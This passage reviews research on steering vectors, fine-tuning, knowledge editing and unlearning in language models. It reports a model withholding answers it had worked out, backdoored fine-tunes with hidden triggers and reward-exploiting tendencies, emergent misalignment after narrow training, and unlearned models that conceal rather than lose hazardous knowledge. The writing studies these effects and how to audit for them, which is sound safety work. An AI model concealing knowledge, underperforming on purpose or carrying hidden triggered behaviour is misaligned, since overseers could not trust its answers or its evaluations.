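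Steering is closely related to fine-tuning. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many parts of a network compute Wh + b, where h is the input, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the result is the same as changing b to b + αv. This change is the same for every input, so any dependence on the input has to come from later layers. LoRA instead adds a product of two small matrices, BA, to W, so its effect, BAh, depends on the input. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, LoRA with matrices of rank 4 has 32,768, and the full layer has nearly 17 million.

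Researchers also have to choose where to read the vector and where to add it, and they mostly use middle layers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only the texts and token positions used to build the vector substantially changed how well steering worked. Steering worked best when the vector was built from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. It was not enough for the behaviour to appear in the text.

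Traditionally, researchers add the vector at every token, including the ones the model generates. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with adding it only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The vectors were trained to make a model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of a set of school maths problems without a vector, 7% with one added at every token, and 79% with one added only at the four prompt tokens.

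Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, in four models and on five tasks. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout while preserving more of the models' general ability. It also influenced the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

Their explanation starts from what an attention head computes, which is a weighted average

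o = Σ aⱼuⱼ / Σ aⱼ,

where uⱼ is the information at token j and aⱼ is the weight the head gives it. An extra word in the prompt adds a term to both sums. Steering an existing token changes its a and its u, and Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, this can give exactly the same average as the extra word. The proof covers one layer and holds the other activations fixed. In a real answer, the effect might persist through the altered activations or through the words the model has already written, and their experiments don't separate the two.

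### An answer the model computes but does not give

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, November 2025), from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a case where a model could work out an answer but often didn't use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

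The cause was in attention. How much a head reads from an earlier token depends on the attention score, which is the inner product of a *query* computed at the current position and a *key* computed at the earlier one. Queries and keys are roughly sums of features, so each pair of a query feature and a key feature raises or lowers the score. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain heads have a query feature for needing an answer and a key feature that marks the correct option. This pair raises the correct option's score, and the heads carry its letter forward to the output.

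Goel and colleagues found that the harmful statement weakened the "correct answer" feature, but the feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases. This suggests that the statement had not usually changed what the model took to be true. The heads' attention had also often moved to the wrong option, which would not have happened if the heads had still chosen correctly and a later step had reversed their choice.

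What interfered was a query feature that is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The team called it "refuse-and-redirect". Paired with key features for harm, it lowered the attention score, by 3.4 standard deviations compared with random pairs of features. Paired with the "correct answer" feature, it had almost no effect. A table with invented scores shows how this can change the choice:

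| Contribution to the attention score | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Need an answer" with "correct answer" | 3 | 1 |
| "Refuse-and-redirect" with "harm" | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

Removing "refuse-and-redirect" from the query would leave scores of 3 and 1, so the correct option would score higher. In the real model, suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%, and attention moved back towards the correct option. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because such a narrow change had the predicted effect on both the attention and the answer.

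The account is still incomplete. In the table, making the wrong option look harmful lowers its score to −2, which should also help, and doing this in the model raised accuracy to 81%. Making the correct option look harmless should help too, but it did not do so consistently in the model. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. They present the work as preliminary.

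The base model, before any training as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so later training must have either created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. Suppressing the feature also doesn't necessarily fix the model, since developers may want it to withhold some answers, and weakening refusals makes it less safe. Another post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a more innocent example of withholding, in which a model playing a small child became more inclined to say "I don't know" to a question it could normally answer.

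### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

In the multiple-choice study, researchers looked for the cause of one known problem. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for problems that nobody has identified in advance. SHIFT removes the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task, and it needs no examples on which the intended rule and the heuristic disagree. In the bracket task, this would mean correcting a model that only counts brackets, even if no strings like `))((` were available.

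Their test was a classifier, built on the small model Pythia-70M, that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get everything right by using gender. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, and estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss.
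2. Have a person look at the texts where each important feature is most active and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

Testing every feature separately would be slow, so the first step uses gradients to estimate each feature's effect. If a feature has activation a and the loss is m, setting the feature to zero changes the loss by roughly −a · ∂m/∂a. The team averaged the gradient over several points between a and zero to make this estimate more accurate. They found 67 important features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the intended task, including some that promote language associated with women.

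The test biographies had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group, such as male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
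| With further training as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training on the original one-sided biographies didn't make the classifier rely on gender again. The method depended on interpretable features. When the team tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

SHIFT relies on a person's judgment instead of balanced data, so it works only if that person can recognise the heuristic. Gender is easy to recognise, but a subtle statistical regularity might not be. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a heuristic could remain in the part they missed.

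### A likelier answer or a different computation

Steering can improve a model's accuracy without making it compute the answer in the intended way. For example, a bracket model might only count brackets. The strings left out of its training all have equal counts but wrong nesting, so the correct answer for them under Nested is always False. A vector that raised the score of False could make the model perfect on those strings, but the model would still not check the nesting, and it would now also reject `(())`, which is correctly nested.

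Something similar happens in real models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined steering vectors that improve reasoning. A vector at the last layer mostly raised the probability of one token at the start of the answer. Inserting that token by hand, without steering, gave a substantial fraction of the accuracy gain. The model could evidently already reason better than it usually did, and the vector mainly gave its answer a better start.

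A vector at an earlier layer can affect more of the computation. According to *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), vectors that control refusal act mainly through the MLPs and the information that attention heads copy, and have much less effect on where the heads attend. Part of what these vectors add through each head is the same for every prompt. The intervention in the multiple-choice study instead changed where the heads attended. If the correct letter varied from question to question, a constant push towards "A" or "B" could not have restored 93% accuracy, so the model must have been using its own knowledge of the right option.

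This suggests testing the intervention on inputs where the intended computation gives different answers. SHIFT passed such a test on the balanced biographies, which included men and women in both professions. The evidence is stronger if the internal steps also change as predicted, as the attention did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How the effect changes with strength

One reason steering is hard to control is that its effect doesn't simply grow with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked this out for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In this model, steering changes the probability p(z) of each token z to

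p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z)).

M(z) is token z's average log probability in the texts that express the concept, minus its average in the other texts. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the concept is joy. Let M be 0 for "table", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| Strength α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
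| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

As steering gets stronger, "happy" first becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it is a joyful word. This happens because log p_α(z) changes at a rate equal to M(z) minus the current average of M over all tokens. "Happy" starts to decline once the growing probability of "ecstatic" raises that average above 1, the value of M for "happy". Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely, so very strong steering makes a model repeat a few extreme words.

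For small α, the model's average loss on its training text rises by roughly ½ · Var(M) · α², where Var(M) is the variance of M, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the loss was already at a minimum. Doubling a small α therefore increases the loss by about four times as much. At very large α, the vector dominates the residual stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

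Taimeskhanov and colleagues found these patterns in eleven real language models, with some exceptions. As they increased α, the share of answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but sometimes punctuation dominated the output instead. In their theory, the strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another.

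Average loss can rise without every ability getting worse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that weak steering sometimes improved results on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction, perhaps because it overlapped with something useful for the test.

Fine-tuning involves a similar trade-off. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct changes to one layer's weights in two models. For all three, the models' preference for the target concept at first grew roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while the models were best at writing coherent, relevant answers near zero strength. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push activations out of the region that later layers have learned to handle.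 A curve based on this idea fitted most of their data very well, but it has several adjustable constants, so the fit is only modest evidence for the explanation.

### Which features and prompts respond

Choosing a feature by what it seems to represent can also fail. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that are active on the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and directly raise the scores of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

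The two features differed in which later features they influence. The effective one was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other was connected to features for colour codes in computer programs. This suggested that the second feature should matter for questions about colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

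To test whether this works more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
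|---|---|
| Texts where it is most active | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts where it is most active, plus later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions predicted the effect of steering barely better than chance. Using connections improved the predictions, but they were still poor, and ten groups is a small sample.

A good steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failure occurred on prompts whose activations pointed away from the steering direction, which suggests that the model did not encode the concept for those prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes, such as one fixed vector being too simple to describe the change a model needs.

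*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why steering one concept disturbs others. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and steering one concept also changes those it overlaps with.

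For each prompt, Gao and colleagues define an axis from the current activations to those of a fluent answer expressing the concept. A vector averaged over many examples rarely points exactly along this axis. If a prompt in the joy example needs a move along (1, 0), the vector (4, 1) moves it 4 units along the axis and 1 unit sideways. Real activations have many sideways directions, which they summarise as a plane at right angles to the axis, like the cross-section of a cylinder. A sideways move helps the concept appear in some sectors of this plane, but in others it strengthens competing concepts and delays the intended one.

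Once the axis is known, researchers can calculate how large the sideways move is, but they can't reliably predict whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, if three concepts point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from equal amounts of the other two. The same sideways move could help in one case and hurt in the other.

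Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts on two older models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of a vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. Prompts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034), which is consistent with the hypothesis but also with many other explanations. The first result is more useful in practice because it means a vector that works at low strength may also break the model's output at a lower strength.

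### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest alternative to steering is to prompt the model. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared how well 23 methods got two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to bring a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects. They measured side effects as an unweighted average across eleven tests, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and safety.

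The table shows part of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with each method at the strength that gave the best overall score. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained steering method that acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
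| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The simple difference of means did worst, gaining little and making the text noticeably less fluent. It kept only 46% of its overall benefit on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the prompt kept all of its own.

Steering looks better in some studies because they measure fewer side effects. Bao and colleagues used a score that combines only concept, relevance and fluency. On Qwen2.5-32B, applying their vector at four prompt tokens scored 1.10, while prompting instead scored 1.06. But the model solved 93% of the maths problems with the prompt and 79% with the vector.

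Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when something works against the requested behavior. Bao and colleagues found that prompts were the easiest method to override when the user told the model to avoid the target concept. In Zhu and Zhu's tests, prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a final answer in a box, but steering was better at getting models to leave the answer unboxed. They suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers and that an instruction alone may not overcome this.

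How researchers train an intervention can matter more than whether it changes the model's weights or its activations. Xu and colleagues trained direct weight changes, LoRA and a steering vector with the same objective, designed to strengthen a concept while preserving the quality of the answer. On ten concepts in Gemma-2-9B, direct weight changes scored 1.62 out of 2, LoRA 1.64 and the steering vector 1.65. A difference of means, which involves no training, scored 1.06.

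## Failures caused by reshaping representations

Most of the steering methods that researchers compared with prompting somewhat weakened a model's other abilities. Developers can weigh this loss once they have measured it. Other failures are more serious because the usual tests miss them. A steering vector for one trait can change a different one, and fine-tuning on one topic can change behaviour on many. Editing a single fact can distort how a model represents related things. A model trained to forget something may still contain the information and only have stopped giving it in its answers.

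### One direction, several behaviours

Preventative steering adds the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to learn it. Two of its developers recommended the method because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But a model can keep its general knowledge and still become more willing to help with harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering has this effect in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*.

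They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. During fine-tuning they added the trait's vector at strengths from 0 to 3, where 0 is ordinary fine-tuning, and they removed it before testing. They mainly measured the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench collection that the model complied with. The table gives the results for hallucination.

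| Model | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector was meant to prevent hallucination, but it had a much larger effect on harmful compliance. Most of that effect appeared at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased, and the answers stayed coherent. A developer who checked only general knowledge, coherence and hallucination would have missed the change in harmful compliance.

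Tang and colleagues suggest that the vectors are partly entangled with refusal. A toy example shows how this could produce their results. Suppose two numbers describe a model: its tendency to invent facts and its willingness to comply with harmful requests. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning data match a model at (10, 2). The weights have to change to produce whatever part of this shift the vector does not.

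| Vector added during training | Tendency to invent facts afterwards | Harmful compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| (1, 1) at strength 2 | 8 | 0 |
| (1, −1) at strength 2 | 8 | 4 |

In the second row, the vector supplies a fifth of the unwanted trait but all of the harmful compliance, so the weights learn none of that compliance. In the third row, the vector points towards refusal. The weights learn to compensate, which leaves the model more compliant than it would have been without any protection.

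Part of the contrast might come from how the researchers scored the trait. A model that invents facts in nearly every answer scores close to 100%, and its score might stay there even after the tendency has weakened considerably. So the percentages alone don't show that the vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. The experiment also didn't compare the vector with a random one. Random vectors had little effect on the trait in Grant and colleagues' tests, but they might still affect refusal.

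Training on hallucination data made the models much less safe. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on hallucination data and 8% after training on sycophancy data, and the gap was similarly large in the other two models. Hallucination steering may mostly have prevented this damage rather than made the models safer. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on the original models, so their results don't show whether any steered model ended up safer than it was before fine-tuning.

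The effects for sycophancy were smaller and less consistent. The table shows how often the models complied with the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another prompt set.

| Model | HarmBench compliance, strength 0 to 3 | XSTest compliance, strength 0 to 3 | Sycophancy score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | 8.5% to about 6.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% to 14% | slight rise | 59.8% |
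| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% to 48% | 42% to 59% | 76.4% |

On Llama, where steering suppressed sycophancy best, harmful compliance rose on one test and fell on the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a change of three or four points could be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall from 72.3% to 4.4% in the hallucination experiment, especially as the other two models also showed large falls.

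The tests also gave conflicting results for hallucination steering. Both Qwen models complied with almost none of the HarmBench prompts but with at least a quarter of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A developer who ran only one safety test could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion. Tang and colleagues recommend using several tests. Their results also support testing at several steering strengths, since harmful compliance on Llama fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose again to 22.0%.

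Steering a finished model avoids fine-tuning but can still cause this problem. Tang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering vectors changed the behaviour they targeted but also weakened the model's safety. In their own experiment, subtracting the vectors from the original models reduced both traits to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they suppressed hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40% at full steering strength.

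In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They report that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a steady score on it is weak evidence that steering has done no harm.

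### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can cause a similar problem without any steering vector. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security vulnerabilities, and the models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Later that year, Betley and another group of colleagues described *weird generalisation*, which can occur even when the training data is harmless. In one experiment, a model learned to use outdated names for birds and then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

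This is in a sense the opposite of learning a heuristic. A bracket model that only counts has learned a rule too crude to cover new strings, while a model that learns from bad medical advice to give bad advice about everything has learned a rule broader than the data required. Both failures happen because more than one rule fits the training data. In the medical case, "give unsafe medical advice" and "give unsafe advice" fit the examples equally well.

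Researchers often describe the broad change as a change of *persona*, a consistent pattern of behaviour with a short description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". If a model already represents such a pattern, training could fit the new examples by making it more active, which would also change the model's behaviour on other topics. In earlier work that fits this account, researchers caused broad misalignment with a rank-one LoRA update at a single middle layer, where steering also produced the most misalignment.

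Finding out whether a trained behaviour has spread to other topics requires asking the model questions on those topics, and nobody can test them all. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether behaviour on one topic predicts behaviour on another.

#### A line between two topics

They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that showed either an unsafe or a sycophantic persona. For the unsafe persona, the training data covered either medical advice or extreme sports. They then asked the models about these and other topics, such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity, and had another language model judge how many answers showed the persona.

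Let p_in be that share for the training topic and p_out the share for another topic. The two were related by

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where α and β are constants for that pair of topics. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. This stretches out the percentages near 0% and 100%, where a change of one point represents a larger change in behaviour than it does near 50%.

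One line with the same α and β fitted all five models reasonably well. R² was at least 0.9 for each of the 14 topic pairs in the main analysis, and 0.97 for medical advice and home repairs. The models differed in how strongly they learned the persona, but models that learned it equally well usually spread it to about the same extent.

Most of the usual ways of restraining fine-tuning only moved a model along the line. Lowering the learning rate or shortening training reduced the spread mainly because the model also learned less about the training topic. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the strength of weight decay changed the slope β by at most 0.13. LoRA changed β by no more than that, even though it restricts the update to small matrices.

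The choice of layers to train did change the slope. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when the team updated only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The next table shows what these slopes would mean, using an invented value of −0.5 for α in both cases.

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | Other topic, slope 0.63 | Other topic, slope 0.37 |
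|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |

A shallower slope reduces the spread once the model has learned the behaviour well, but with equal values of α it increases the spread when the model has barely learned it. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore claim a benefit only for well-learned behaviour.

The slope was lower for the last layers than for the first in all ten pairs of topics for the unsafe persona, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Training only the last layers also gave a lower slope than training the whole of Qwen2.5-14B, typically by 0.28. Training only the last layers is therefore a plausible defence when developers want a model to learn something from a narrow dataset but suspect it would also learn something bad.

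The method did not work for sycophancy. Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the models were about as sycophantic on other topics as on the training topic. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

#### How far the prediction goes

Developers can use the fitted line only after measuring both topics in some other models. They can then skip testing every new model on the second topic, but the line can't predict effects on a topic that nobody thought to test. All the topics in the study also called for advice, so the spread from one to another was less surprising than the jump from bird names to the 19th century. A line fitted to medical and sports questions is little help in predicting such a jump.

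The predictions were also less accurate for models not used to fit the line. For these models, the median R² was still 0.94 for sycophancy, but it was 0.67 for unsafe answers. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16 from sports to medical advice, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, so their line would have poorly predicted how OLMo's behaviour on medical questions changed.

It is also unclear why the choice of layers matters. One possible explanation is that the features behind broad behaviour are easier to change in certain layers. Steering in those layers might then also spread the behaviour more. But when Qwen2.5-14B was steered, the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, while the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a vector best produces a behaviour therefore don't reliably predict where training will make it spread.

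Broad generalisation can also be useful. Anthropic relied on it when training on advice about users' dilemmas to improve Claude's behaviour in very different situations. A method that confined all learning to the training topic would have prevented this improvement as well as the harmful generalisation.

### Fine-tuning with existing neurons

The effects of narrow training could spread to other topics because the training reuses parts of the model that already serve many topics. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the same neurons before and after fine-tuning and found evidence that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

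Shone and Dunlap looked at both the texts that activate each neuron and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes when a neuron is active but not the vector it adds, researchers can interpret the change using what they already know about the neuron.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a test of whether this helps to find hidden behaviour. The researchers collected 68 LoRA updates, of which 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a tendency to exploit flaws in a reward. The other ten were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, without knowing what any model had learned.

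| Tools available to the auditor | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| The same, plus information about neurons | 75% |

In one case, a model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, and testing more topics would not have revealed it unless a prompt included that year. When given information about the neurons, the auditor identified the behaviour in all three attempts.

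This supports the idea that the changes fine-tuning makes to a model can be described in terms of functions the model already had. It is weaker evidence that reuse explains why a persona spreads. To test that, researchers could prevent the reused neurons from changing during narrow training and check whether the behaviour stays within its topic. Training might still produce the broader behaviour in another way, as it did when Grant and colleagues deleted the "evil" direction from the gradient.

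The audit had advantages that a real one would lack, since the researchers knew the correct answers and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the findings against descriptions of the training. The comparison is still useful because one auditor did better with the extra information, which improved the results for 31 of the 68 models and worsened them for only one.

### Editing one fact in a structured representation

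If neurons serve several purposes, changing one fact may affect others. *Knowledge editing* alters a model's weights to replace one fact, for example after a company appoints a new director. Developers usually want everything else to stay the same, but editing can also make the model worse at recalling other facts and at reasoning. Nishi and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) starts from the idea that a model's representations arrange related entities in a structured shape. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, places the months around a circle. Adding a new fact by editing the model may bend that shape, which also moves entities the edit didn't target. Nishi and colleagues called this *representation shattering* and predicted that it would be worse when the new answer lies far from the old one on the shape.

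To measure it, they recorded the distance between every pair of entities before and after an edit. If D₀ is the table of distances before the edit and D₁ the table afterwards, the distortion is

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a model represents four kings, A to D, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, in the order in which they reigned.

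| Change | New positions of A, B, C, D | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| D moves to C's position | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0.39 |
| D moves to A's position | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0.74 |
| A and D change places | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.45 |

The longer move causes more distortion, as the hypothesis predicts. In the last row, R is large even though the overall shape stays the same, because the model now has the wrong king in two of the places. Only the kings involved in the edit change position in this example, whereas the hypothesis is about edits that also move other kings.

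Nishi and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial set of related facts so that the correct structure would be known. They found that editing one fact distorted the representations of other entities, and that this distortion was associated with worse recall and reasoning. They also found signs of the effect in pretrained language models.

However, a high R does not by itself mean that an edit has failed, because R measures how much representations move, whether the change is necessary or damaging. Some facts should change together. If a historian discovers that king D reigned first, the answers to several questions about the order of succession should change, so even a perfect edit would have an R well above 0.

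The geometry may also matter less than it appears to. Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to calculate with months by moving around the circle that represents them, so bending the circle might do little harm to those calculations. An edit could also damage a model by disturbing its weights in general, distorting the shape only as a by-product. One could test this by comparing the edit with random weight changes of the same size. If the random changes distorted the representations less but harmed reasoning just as much, it would be doubtful that the distortion causes the damage.

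More recent work on neurons suggests that facts are also hard to change separately because one neuron can contribute to unrelated facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening this neuron to remove knowledge of the program could affect an answer about the Bible.

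Most facts also depended on many neurons. According to the news report, removing 15 of the 18 facts the researchers tested took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped the model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Borges was also a famous Latin American writer, so the answer fitted the remaining clues.

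These experiments changed neurons directly and did not test knowledge editing or measure distances between entities. They support the broader point that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for different facts, but not the prediction that edits between more distant entities cause more damage.

To detect either problem, developers would need to ask about the neighbours of the edited fact and about what follows from it. Checking only the new answer and a few unrelated subjects would miss both. After moving king D, for instance, they could ask who reigned before B, who reigned after C and how many kings came between A and D. They would need to decide beforehand which of those answers should change. If the shattering hypothesis is correct, an edit that updates all the answers that should change might do less damage than one that inserts a single new fact into the old structure, but this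 would need testing.

### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that could help with cyberattacks. Researchers often test it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing should get about 25% right. If a model's score falls to that level while the model keeps its general knowledge, the unlearning appears to have worked.

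But a model can reach the same score with all of its knowledge intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports an experiment that changed Zephyr-7B's activations while it ran but not its weights, so whatever the weights stored about cybersecurity was still there. The model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

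Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that other researchers had put through various kinds of unlearning. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. 14 of the 23 models still gave the highest probability to the correct answer for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the unlearned models had scored close to 25% on the ordinary test, which is the score expected from guessing.

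The researchers conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the computation that would normally produce the answer. The methods that produced these models did best on the ordinary test. In other models, the answer seems to emerge in the middle of the network, and later layers suppress it before it reaches the output.

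Training rewarded a change in the model's outputs, and blocking an answer was one way to achieve that, so the model need not be pretending. The bracket task had the same difficulty, because two rules that gave the same answers had the same loss. Here, the loss on the unlearning data can be similar whether the model lacks some knowledge or has it but fails to use it.

A study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts found a similar gap with a different kind of test. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that seemed to have forgotten information when given standard tests could still reveal it when researchers varied the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal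 Forgotten Facts* (2026).

#### Whether the test asks about the right knowledge

The unlearning may never have targeted some of the remaining knowledge. WMDP comes with a collection of texts for the model to forget, and its questions are supposed to test what those texts contain. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the correct answers share any important words with the texts. 92.9% of the biology answers did, but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers did, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model could therefore forget everything in the texts and still answer many of the cybersecurity questions from other knowledge.

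This weakens the case that the unlearning methods failed at their task. It also makes a very low score look more suspicious. Take Zephyr-7B, which got 43.1% right at the start, and assume it did equally well on all types of question. If perfect unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 46.1% of questions with a matching word and left the rest alone, its new score would be

0.461 × 25% + 0.539 × 43.1% ≈ 35%.

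This estimate is rough, because a shared word does not mean the text contains the answer. But it suggests that a method that lowers the score to 25% probably does more than remove what the model learned from the texts. It may be suppressing answers about cybersecurity in general, as Shone and Dunlap's account of the trigger would predict.

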